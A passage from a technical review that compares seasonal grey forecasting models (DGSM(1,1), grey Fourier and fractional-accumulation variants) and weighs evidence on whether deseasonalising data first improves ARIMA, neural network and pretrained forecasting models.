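For air pollution, DGSM(1,1) had an average error of 1.2% in 2018, against 6.6% for SGM(1,1). In 2019, DGSM(1,1) did worse, with an error of 12.2% against 10.5%. Fixed seasonal amounts suited the falling series until the pattern changed again. For natural gas, the new model leads by half a percentage point. Its RMSE is slightly higher than that of SFGM(1,1) (16.24 against 16.05), although the paper claims it is the lowest.

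Zhou and colleagues also shortened the gas sample one month at a time, from 108 months to 24, and DGSM(1,1) had the lowest average error at every length. These runs all forecast the same twelve months of 2018, so they test sensitivity to sample length but add no evidence about other years.

### Sine and cosine terms

Sine and cosine waves can describe a yearly pattern with fewer numbers than one constant per month. The general grey Fourier model puts them on the right-hand side of the differential equation:

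$$\frac{dx^{(1)}}{dt} + a\,x^{(1)} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c_i\cos\frac{2\pi i t}{m} + d_i\sin\frac{2\pi i t}{m}\right]$$

The order $N$ is the number of waves. The first wave completes one cycle a year, the second completes two, and so on. Once the forecaster has chosen $N$, least squares gives all the coefficients.

*Bayesian Parameter Estimations for Grey System Models in Online Traffic Speed Predictions* (2021) describes the simplest version, which has a single sine term, $b_1\sin(\omega t) + b_2$, and only three least-squares parameters. With a sine alone, the peak cannot shift to fit the data. In quarterly data with a yearly cycle, the sine takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it can separate the first quarter from the third but not the second from the fourth. Adding a cosine removes this restriction.

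For monthly data, one sine and one cosine reduce the number of parameters from thirteen to four. This works when the season swings smoothly between summer and winter, but a single yearly wave captures only 2/11, or 18%, of the variation in a one-month peak such as Christmas sales. China's wind power peaks twice a year, in the second and fourth quarters, and one yearly wave would miss about two thirds of the seasonal variation that DGSM(1,1) estimates for it. A model with enough waves to reproduce any seasonal pattern has as many parameters as DGSM(1,1) and produces the same kind of forecast, an exponential trend plus fixed seasonal amounts.

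Several newer models let the waves grow or shrink. In *A novel time-varying grey Fourier model for variable amplitude seasonal fluctuation sequences*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024) combine Fourier terms with terms that change linearly over time. The simplest way is to replace each coefficient $c_i$ with $c_i + c_i' t$ and each $d_i$ with $d_i + d_i' t$, which doubles the number of seasonal coefficients. Their method limits $N$ using the sampling theorem from signal processing, then picks the value that best forecasts held-back data.

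On an artificial monthly series, Liu and colleagues' model had a MAPE of 0.01%. An error that small is possible only when the series has almost no noise and follows the shape the model assumes. On monthly electricity use in China's primary industries, its fitting and test errors were both below 5%, and it beat a Fourier model with fixed amplitude, SGM(1,1), SARIMA and support vector regression. The comparison with the fixed-amplitude model is the most informative, because the main difference between the two is the flexibility that Liu and colleagues added.

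Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting seasonal demand for retail*, use Fourier functions to let the grey model's parameters vary over time. If the development coefficient follows the season, the seasonal swings can grow with the series, as they do with multiplicative factors. An algorithm chooses the order from the data. They tested the model on retail sales from the public M5 forecasting competition against other grey models, statistical methods and neural networks, and found it more accurate than popular seasonal methods. The competition data make this stronger evidence than most tests of grey models provide, but it supports a different model from deseasonalised GM(1,1).

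### The models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models mostly combine seasonal factors, grouping or waves with two further ingredients, a modified accumulation and settings that a search algorithm tunes. Fractional accumulation, which Sui and Qian had already used in 2021, gives older observations less weight in the running total:

$$x^{(r)}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{k-j+r-1}{k-j}\,x^{(0)}(j)$$

With $r = 1$ every weight is 1, so the formula gives the ordinary running total. With $r = 0.5$ the weights, from the newest observation back, are 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. Least squares cannot estimate $r$ directly, so researchers use methods such as particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidate values at once and moves them towards the best found so far.

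*A Novel Seasonal Grey Prediction Model with Weighted Fractional Order Accumulation Operator* (2025) adds this to the grouped model for China's quarterly gas production. It tunes $r$ and a second weight $\lambda$ that also favours new data. Where an outside disturbance has affected the series, it first applies a "weakening buffer", which replaces each value with the average of that value and all later ones. This turns 100, 110, 121, 133.1 into 116.0, 121.4, 127.1, 133.1, cutting growth from 10% to just under 5%. A forecaster who uses the buffer therefore has to believe that the recent growth will not continue.

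*A Novel Seasonal Weighted Fractional Nonlinear Grey Bernoulli Model* (2026), also about China's gas production, combines four devices in one model: seasonal factors, fractional weights, a sine term and a power $n$. The power comes from the Bernoulli equation,

$$\frac{dx^{(1)}}{dt} + a\,x^{(1)} = b\left(x^{(1)}\right)^n$$

which bends the trend away from a pure exponential and reduces to GM(1,1) when $n = 0$. The factors and the sine term can both describe the same yearly pattern, so a short series may not determine how much of it belongs to each.

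Other models add powers of time to the waves. *A Novel Seasonal Grey Model with Time Power Terms* (2025) fits and tests one on a total of 24 quarters of Guangzhou's electricity consumption, from 2018 to 2023. *A Flexible Time Power Grey Fourier Model for Nonlinear Seasonal Time Series* (2025) uses held-back data to choose the number of waves and the power of time, and tests the result on monthly air pollution and quarterly wind power. *Data-driven time-varying discrete grey model for demand forecasting* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses polynomials in time for the parameters and an algorithm to choose the structure. *A discrete systematic grey model with seasonal time-varying effects and its application* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the seasonal effects vary over time.

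The three seasonal models for gas and for Guangzhou's electricity all outperformed their comparison models. But each result comes from a single series, which was also a weakness of the earlier tests of deseasonalised GM(1,1), and these models have more settings to tune.

### Does the flexibility pay in a short series?

*Forecasting Renewable Energy Generation* (Zhou, Jiang and Chang, 2023) makes a more demanding comparison because it includes Holt–Winters. Its model extends DGSM(1,1) with a time trend, a tuned accumulation order and a tuned limit on how many observations enter each running total. The model seems to have been tuned using 2021 as a trial year, then tested on 2022 data held back from tuning, which is good practice. The table gives the test MAPE for four of the seven models.

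| Model | China, renewables | United States, wind | India, hydropower |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tuned model | 7.0% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Holt–Winters | 7.9% | 8.9% | 9.8% |
| DGSM(1,1) | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| SARIMA | 11.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |

(The errors printed for the new model in India do not match its printed forecasts, which give a MAPE of 6.6%.)

The tuned model was the most accurate in all three cases, but Holt–Winters came within a percentage point of it in two. For China, the tuned model's advantage depends on February 2022, when its error was 4.7% and that of Holt–Winters was 23.7%. Over the other ten months Holt–Winters was more accurate, with an error of 6.3% against 7.3%.

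DGSM(1,1) failed on American wind power because its seasonal amounts are fixed. The 252 months of fitting data start in 2001, when output was far smaller, so the average seasonal swing was much too small for 2022. The forecast gap between the strongest and weakest months of 2022 was about a quarter of the actual gap. Zhou, Jiang and Chang attribute the error to the length of the sample. Multiplicative factors would be the simpler remedy, since they let the swings grow without extra parameters.

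Tuning a model's settings sometimes changes very little. Sui and Qian's model had a MAPE of 9.6% for 2017–2018 and 6.1% for 2019 to early 2020, compared with 11.1% and 11.2% for SGM(1,1). Its tuned accumulation order was 0.958, which is close enough to 1 that an observation 19 quarters old still has a weight of 0.86. The other tuned setting, a correction to the starting value, changes the forecasts by less than 0.02%. The two models also differ in their seasonal factors and in whether they smooth the trend, and either difference could explain more of the improvement than the tuning.

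In *A new adaptive grey seasonal model for time series forecasting tasks*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2023) tested the parts of their model by removing them one at a time. Every part improved the forecasts of China's quarterly GDP. Such tests are the right way to justify a complicated model, although these used only one series.

In *A novel self-adaptive nonlinear grey Bernoulli model*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ask whether tuning more parameters makes Bernoulli-type grey models more likely to overfit, a question they say researchers have paid too little attention. They address it with rolling cross-validation. They fit the model to the early data, forecast the next few values, move the starting point forward and repeat, then choose the settings with the lowest average forecast error. Their data are annual. A seasonal forecaster with four years of data would need at least two for the first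 fit, leaving at most two trial years. As the machinery data showed, the best method can change from one year to the next, so two trial years are a weak basis for choosing several settings.

For three to five years of data, the evidence favours models with few parameters. Choosing correctly between ratios and amounts adds no parameters and can matter a lot. Joint estimation, as in DGSM(1,1), also adds none and avoids the error in season averages, though ratio-to-moving-average factors largely avoid it too. Separate growth rates and drifting factors need either a longer series or a change large enough to stand out from the noise.

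Averaging several models is an easier way to add flexibility. In the tests of *A Flexible Time Power Grey Fourier Model for Nonlinear Seasonal Time Series*, combinations of the new model with statistical and machine-learning models were more accurate than the new model alone. Each model's weight was inversely proportional to its error variance. For example, error variances of 4 and 9 give weights of 0.69 and 0.31, and the combined variance is 2.8 if the errors are independent. In practice, forecasts of the same series tend to miss in the same direction, so the gain is usually smaller.

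## Does removing the season first help other forecasting methods?

Many forecasting methods can model a season themselves, so their users can either remove it first or let the model estimate it together with the trend. Which option they choose usually matters little, as long as they account for the season, which matters a great deal.

### Allowing for the season at all

In the M-competition, using seasonal factors reduced MAPE from 23.0% to 17.7% in forecasts of 68 monthly series up to 18 months ahead. Armstrong, who compares this result with shrinkage, calls seasonal factors one of the most important ways to improve accuracy, but adds that they sometimes increase errors.

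This figure shows what a forecaster loses by ignoring the season. It doesn't show that dividing by seasonal factors works better than using a seasonal model, which might have achieved the same gain. The large improvements that Tseng and colleagues found when they deseasonalised data for GM(1,1) have the same limitation.

### Removing the season first or modelling it jointly

Peter Ellis's *Does seasonally adjusting first help forecasting?* (freerangestats.info, 2017) compared removing the season before forecasting with handling it inside the model. Ellis used automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing to forecast all 2,977 quarterly and monthly series from the M3 competition and a tourism forecasting competition, 8 quarters or 18 to 24 months ahead. He ran every version with and without a Box–Cox transformation, a type of power transformation that includes the logarithm and evens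 out swings that grow with the level of the series.

To remove the season, Ellis used STL, which lets the seasonal component change slowly from year to year. His procedure fits a non-seasonal model to the adjusted series and then adds back the last year of the seasonal component. For a seasonal period of $m$, the forecasts for the first year are

$$\hat y_{n+h} = \hat d_{n+h} + \hat S_{n+h-m}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, m$$

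where $\hat d$ is the forecast of the adjusted series and $\hat S$ is the estimated seasonal component. In the second year the procedure uses the same $m$ values again. If the December component was 30, 34 and 37 in the last three years, it adds 37 to every future December, while a fixed seasonal amount would be the average, 33.7. With a Box–Cox transformation, the addition takes place on the transformed scale.

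The table gives the estimated effect of adjusting first on the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which was around 1 for a typical series.

| Method | With Box–Cox | Without Box–Cox |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | −0.065 | −0.031 |
| Exponential smoothing | −0.006 | −0.003 |

The gain for ARIMA is small, and the effect on exponential smoothing is not statistically significant. Results for individual series varied widely in both directions. After allowing for differences between series, individual errors still had a standard deviation of 0.40, about six times the largest effect in the table. The type of data also mattered far more than removing the season, since errors were about 0.6 higher for tourism series than for M3 series.

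About half of the gain for ARIMA seems to come from extreme cases. When Ellis left out the highest and lowest tenth of the errors, adjusting first lowered the average from 1.020 to 0.987 with Box–Cox and from 0.993 to 0.976 without it. A likely reason is that automatic ARIMA sometimes chooses a poor seasonal model, and removing the season first prevents this. (The page's corresponding averages for exponential smoothing look unreliable, because three of the four repeat ARIMA figures from the row below.)

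Ellis notes that STL is not the most advanced form of seasonal adjustment. His test is also weak evidence about seasonal factors averaged over all years, because his procedure uses the seasonal component from the last year of data.

### The dispute over neural networks

A neural network forecasts each value from a chosen set of inputs, usually earlier values of the series. In theory it can approximate almost any pattern, so in the 1990s many researchers expected it to learn the season unaided. In an early test, *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts* (Hill and colleagues, 1996) found that networks forecast the M-competition's monthly and quarterly series significantly better than traditional methods. Those networks used deseasonalised data, however, so the test did not show whether they could learn the season themselves.

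Nelson and colleagues (1999), in *Time series forecasting using neural networks*, tested how much deseasonalising the data mattered. They trained new networks on the raw data of the 68 monthly series and compared them with the earlier networks, which were trained on deseasonalised data. Where a series had a season, the earlier networks were significantly more accurate. Nelson and colleagues argued that a network that must also learn the season needs more inputs, and that a larger network fits noise more easily.

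Chu and Zhang (2003), in *A comparative study of linear and nonlinear models*, gave the networks a better chance to learn the season. They forecast monthly US retail sales for five years, each time from the previous ten years of data. They let the networks use sales from up to 36 earlier months, and chose among 70 designs by accuracy on the last two years before the test. For the deseasonalised version they used X-12-ARIMA. Another network's only inputs were time and dummy variables for the month being forecast. The table gives the MAPE for each test year.

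| Test year | ARIMA | Network, raw data | Network, deseasonalised data | Network, time and month dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.70% | 1.46% | 1.52% | 0.98% |
| 1996 | 1.61% | 2.16% | 1.80% | 1.76% |
| 1997 | 1.83% | 1.56% | 1.55% | 1.15% |
| 1998 | 1.77% | 1.75% | 1.45% | 1.10% |
| 1999 | 2.30% | 2.29% | 1.69% | 3.44% |
| Mean | 1.84% | 1.84% | 1.60% | 1.68% |

The network with deseasonalised data had the lowest mean error, and its advantage over the network with raw data was statistically significant. But the network with month dummies, which models trend and season together, beat both in each of the first four years. Its error averaged 1.25% over those years, compared with 1.58% for the network with deseasonalised data.

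The dummy-variable network failed in 1999 because it had no past sales as inputs and so could not detect that sales were rising faster than in earlier years. Chu and Zhang observe that the dummy-variable models followed the seasonal pattern fairly well that year but forecast too low throughout. The error was therefore in the trend, and it isn't evidence against modelling the season and trend together.

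Zhang and Qi (2005) compared neural networks with SARIMA on simulated and real data. They found that the networks could not capture trend or season effectively from raw data. Removing either one greatly reduced the errors, and removing both worked best. Zhang and Kline (2007), in *Quarterly Time-Series Forecasting With Neural Networks*, extended the work to 756 quarterly M3 series and 48 network designs, and again found that deseasonalising helped.

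In 2007, Curry argued that Zhang and Qi's result might reflect a poor choice of inputs, because a network needs inputs that reach far enough back to cover the seasonal pattern. The same year, Crone and Dhawan showed that networks could model monthly patterns reliably from past values alone when given enough of them.

### When "deseasonalising" means something else

Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Modelling Deterministic Seasonality with Artificial Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, report the strongest result against removing the season. They selected 60 monthly transport series that passed tests for a stable seasonal pattern and compared seven ways of giving a neural network the seasonal information. The next table shows five of these ways, with exponential smoothing as a benchmark. The error measure is sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the actual and forecast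 values.

| Treatment of the season | sMAPE on test data |
|---|---|
| Seasonal indices as an input | 16.70% |
| Twelve month dummies | 16.85% |
| One sine and one cosine | 17.53% |
| Exponential smoothing (benchmark) | 17.64% |
| Past values, including the same month a year earlier | 20.10% |
| Season removed | 20.69% |

The network with the season removed had the largest error. However, Kourentzes and Crone removed the season by seasonal differencing, which subtracts the value from a year earlier, and not by dividing by seasonal factors. If each observation is a stable seasonal value plus noise $z_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference is

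$$y_t - y_{t-12} = z_t - z_{t-12}$$

which has variance $2\sigma^2$. Last year's noise enters the forecast, so the typical error grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41. Their simulations agree with this calculation. On one of the noisiest artificial series, the mean absolute error on the validation data was 11.19 with differencing and 7.94 with seasonal indices, a ratio of 1.41.

Seasonal factors averaged over many years add much less noise than seasonal differencing. The artificial series had about 13 years of training data, so estimating factors from it would raise the typical error by only about 4%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against seasonal differencing when the pattern is stable, but it doesn't test division by factors.

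Like deseasonalising, the winning method starts by estimating an index for each month separately. It then gives the indices to the network as an input. The network that had to learn the seasonal pattern from past values did almost as badly as the one with differenced data. The results therefore support estimating the seasonal pattern explicitly, whether the forecaster then divides by it or uses it as an input.

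### The test on 1,045 series

In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared ways of preparing data for a standard neural network, using 1,045 monthly M3 series. They deseasonalised a series only if its values twelve months apart were significantly correlated, and used the classical multiplicative method to do so. The table gives the average error for forecasts one month ahead.

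| Preparation | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| None | 9.15% |
| Box–Cox transformation | 8.97% |
| Deseasonalising | 8.16% |
| Deseasonalising and Box–Cox | 7.96% |
| Removing a straight-line trend | 10.43% |
| Deseasonalising and removing the trend | 9.56% |

Deseasonalising alone reduced the error by 11%. Removing the trend raised it, contrary to what Zhang and Qi found. Measured by MASE, however, removing the trend made almost no difference once the data had been deseasonalised (0.56 against 0.57).

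This comparison is also unfair to networks given raw data. The network's inputs were at most the five previous months, so they never included the same month a year earlier, and the network had little chance of learning an annual pattern. The 11% mostly measures the value of seasonal information, since the network had hardly any until the data were deseasonalised.

Later networks learn from many series at once, which gives them more examples of each season. Three years of sales data for a thousand products include three thousand Decembers, compared with three for a single product. In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) concluded that such networks can model the season directly when the series share a similar seasonal pattern, and recommended deseasonalising otherwise. This probably explains part of the earlier disagreement, because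 a network trained on one short series cannot learn the seasonal pattern from other series.

*Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) warns that it may be better to skip seasonal adjustment when the season is too noisy or the series too short for a reliable decomposition. A network can then still learn something from other series. GM(1,1) can't, though the forecaster can pool or shrink the seasonal factors.

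### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

Current neural networks often separate trend and season inside the model. *Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes one common method, which takes a moving average as the trend and treats the remainder as the seasonal part. Another method keeps the strongest waves in the data as the seasonal part. The moving-average method resembles the first step of classical decomposition, but it doesn't average each month's values across years into fixed seasonal factors, so its seasonal part also contains the noise.

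Pretrained forecasting models learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast a new one without further training. In an early test, *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025), repeating the last seasonal period beat all six pretrained models on every data set, typically with half the scaled error of TimesFM, Google's model. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that by July 2026, three pretrained models beat every listed statistical and neural method on GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark.

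Public benchmarks may overstate the accuracy of these models, because their training data can include the test series. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided this problem by generating 7,200 new series to test TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. The series came from nine known processes and had between 24 and 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. The classical methods were given the seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

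TimesFM-3 was the safest choice. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and series length, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. The worst classical failures occurred with only 24 months of seasonal data, where automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing fell back to non-seasonal models. But with at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

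Forecasters with two years of data have reason to distrust automatic joint modelling, since the software may drop the season. Deseasonalising forces the season into the forecast, but the seasonal factors are very noisy because each month has only one ratio. A pretrained model is a serious alternative for a series this short, although TimesFM-3 is licensed only for non-commercial use.

TimesFM-3 loses its lead on real data. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, Ebrahim and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh. On 101 macroeconomic series from after its documented training period, its performance did not differ significantly from that of the classical methods.

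Pretrained models can also fail on very simple curves. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on artificial patterns that should be easy to continue. All three did poorly on exponential growth, the one shape that GM(1,1) fits almost perfectly, and their forecasts of trends and repeating patterns were biased towards the historical average. Extra training on exponential curves cut Chronos-2's errors on such curves by more than half. A deseasonalised grey model might therefore beat these three on a series with steady growth and a stable season, though the tests did not include such a model.

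These comparisons all test pretrained models against other methods, so they don't show whether deseasonalising the input first would improve a pretrained model's forecasts.

### What carries over to GM(1,1)

The dispute over removing the season first concerns methods that can also model it directly. ARIMA can include seasonal terms, exponential smoothing can update seasonal factors, and a neural network can use last year's values or month dummies. An unmodified GM(1,1) can do none of these, so it needs deseasonalised data even if networks can learn a season unaided. Evidence that networks benefit from deseasonalised data also doesn't show how good the grey equation is.

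For the comparison that the grey tests lack, with another trend method on the same deseasonalised data, the Theta method is the obvious rival. It won the M3 competition and normally deseasonalises and reseasonalises in the same way. In between, it fits a straight line $\ell(t)$ to the deseasonalised series $d(t)$ and forms a second series, $2d(t) - \ell(t)$, which doubles the distance of each point from the line. Simple exponential smoothing gives this second series a final level $s_n$, and the forecast is the average of the two:

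$$\hat d(n+h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(n+h) + s_n\right]$$

Since $s_n$ stays constant, the forecast rises by only half the slope of the line each period.

Damped-trend smoothing is similarly cautious. It starts from the latest smoothed level $L_n$ and trend $b_n$, and lets the trend fade:

$$\hat d(n+h) = L_n + \left(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h\right) b_n, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1$$

With $\phi = 0.9$ and a trend of 4 units a quarter, the forecast rises by 3.6 units in the first quarter and 2.6 in the fourth. The total rise never exceeds 36 units, however long the horizon.

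GM(1,1) forecasts grow at a constant rate. The next table compares GM(1,1) with Theta on the true level from the twelve-quarter example, assuming the forecaster knows the seasonal factors. The comparison makes the same two changes to the series as the earlier test of how many years to use. The table gives the forecast errors for the first and fourth quarters of year 4.

| Series | GM(1,1) | Theta |
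|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 3% a quarter | 0.0%, 0.0% | −1.7%, −6.7% |
| Growth slows to 1% in year 3 | +3.5%, +7.3% | 0.0%, +0.1% |
| Last observation 3% too high | +1.2%, +1.7% | +1.3%, −3.8% |

GM(1,1) is clearly better if growth continues, and Theta if it slows. Theta is almost exact in the second row partly by luck, because half the slope of its line happens to match the new growth. Which case is more common can only be judged from real series, and the M3 results favour cautious forecasts of growth. The next table shows average sMAPE from Makridakis and colleagues for the 1,045 monthly series.

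| Method | Season | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | Removed first | 8.96% | 10.53% | 13.19% |
| Damped trend | Removed first | 8.96% | 10.63% | 13.46% |
| Simple smoothing, no trend | Removed first | 9.17% | 10.85% | 13.77% |
| Holt's method, full trend | Removed first | 9.07% | 11.18% | 14.29% |
| ARIMA | In the model | 8.93% | 11.08% | 13.84% |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | In the model | 9.07% | 10.98% | 13.74% |

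Theta and the damped trend did slightly better beyond six months than the two methods that model the season directly. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to deseasonalising first. But it shows that simple methods using deseasonalised data can compete with more elaborate seasonal models.

Holt's method is the closest of the six to GM(1,1) because it extends the estimated trend without damping it, though along a straight line. For forecasts more than six months ahead, it was less accurate than simple smoothing, which assumes no trend. GM(1,1) extends the trend along an exponential curve, which rises faster than a straight line, so it may well have the same problem on series like these. This is a prediction, because GM(1,1) was not among the methods tested and the M3 series are longer than most grey samples.

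A good test would also repeat the forecasts from many starting points, as *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) does to judge a new method of seasonal adjustment. It forecasts the next twelve months of eight monthly US economic series, once for each December from 2000 to 2023, using only the data up to that month. This gives 192 full-year forecasts for each method. The same design would suit a test of GM(1,1) against Theta and damped-trend smoothing, with each sample cut to three or four years.
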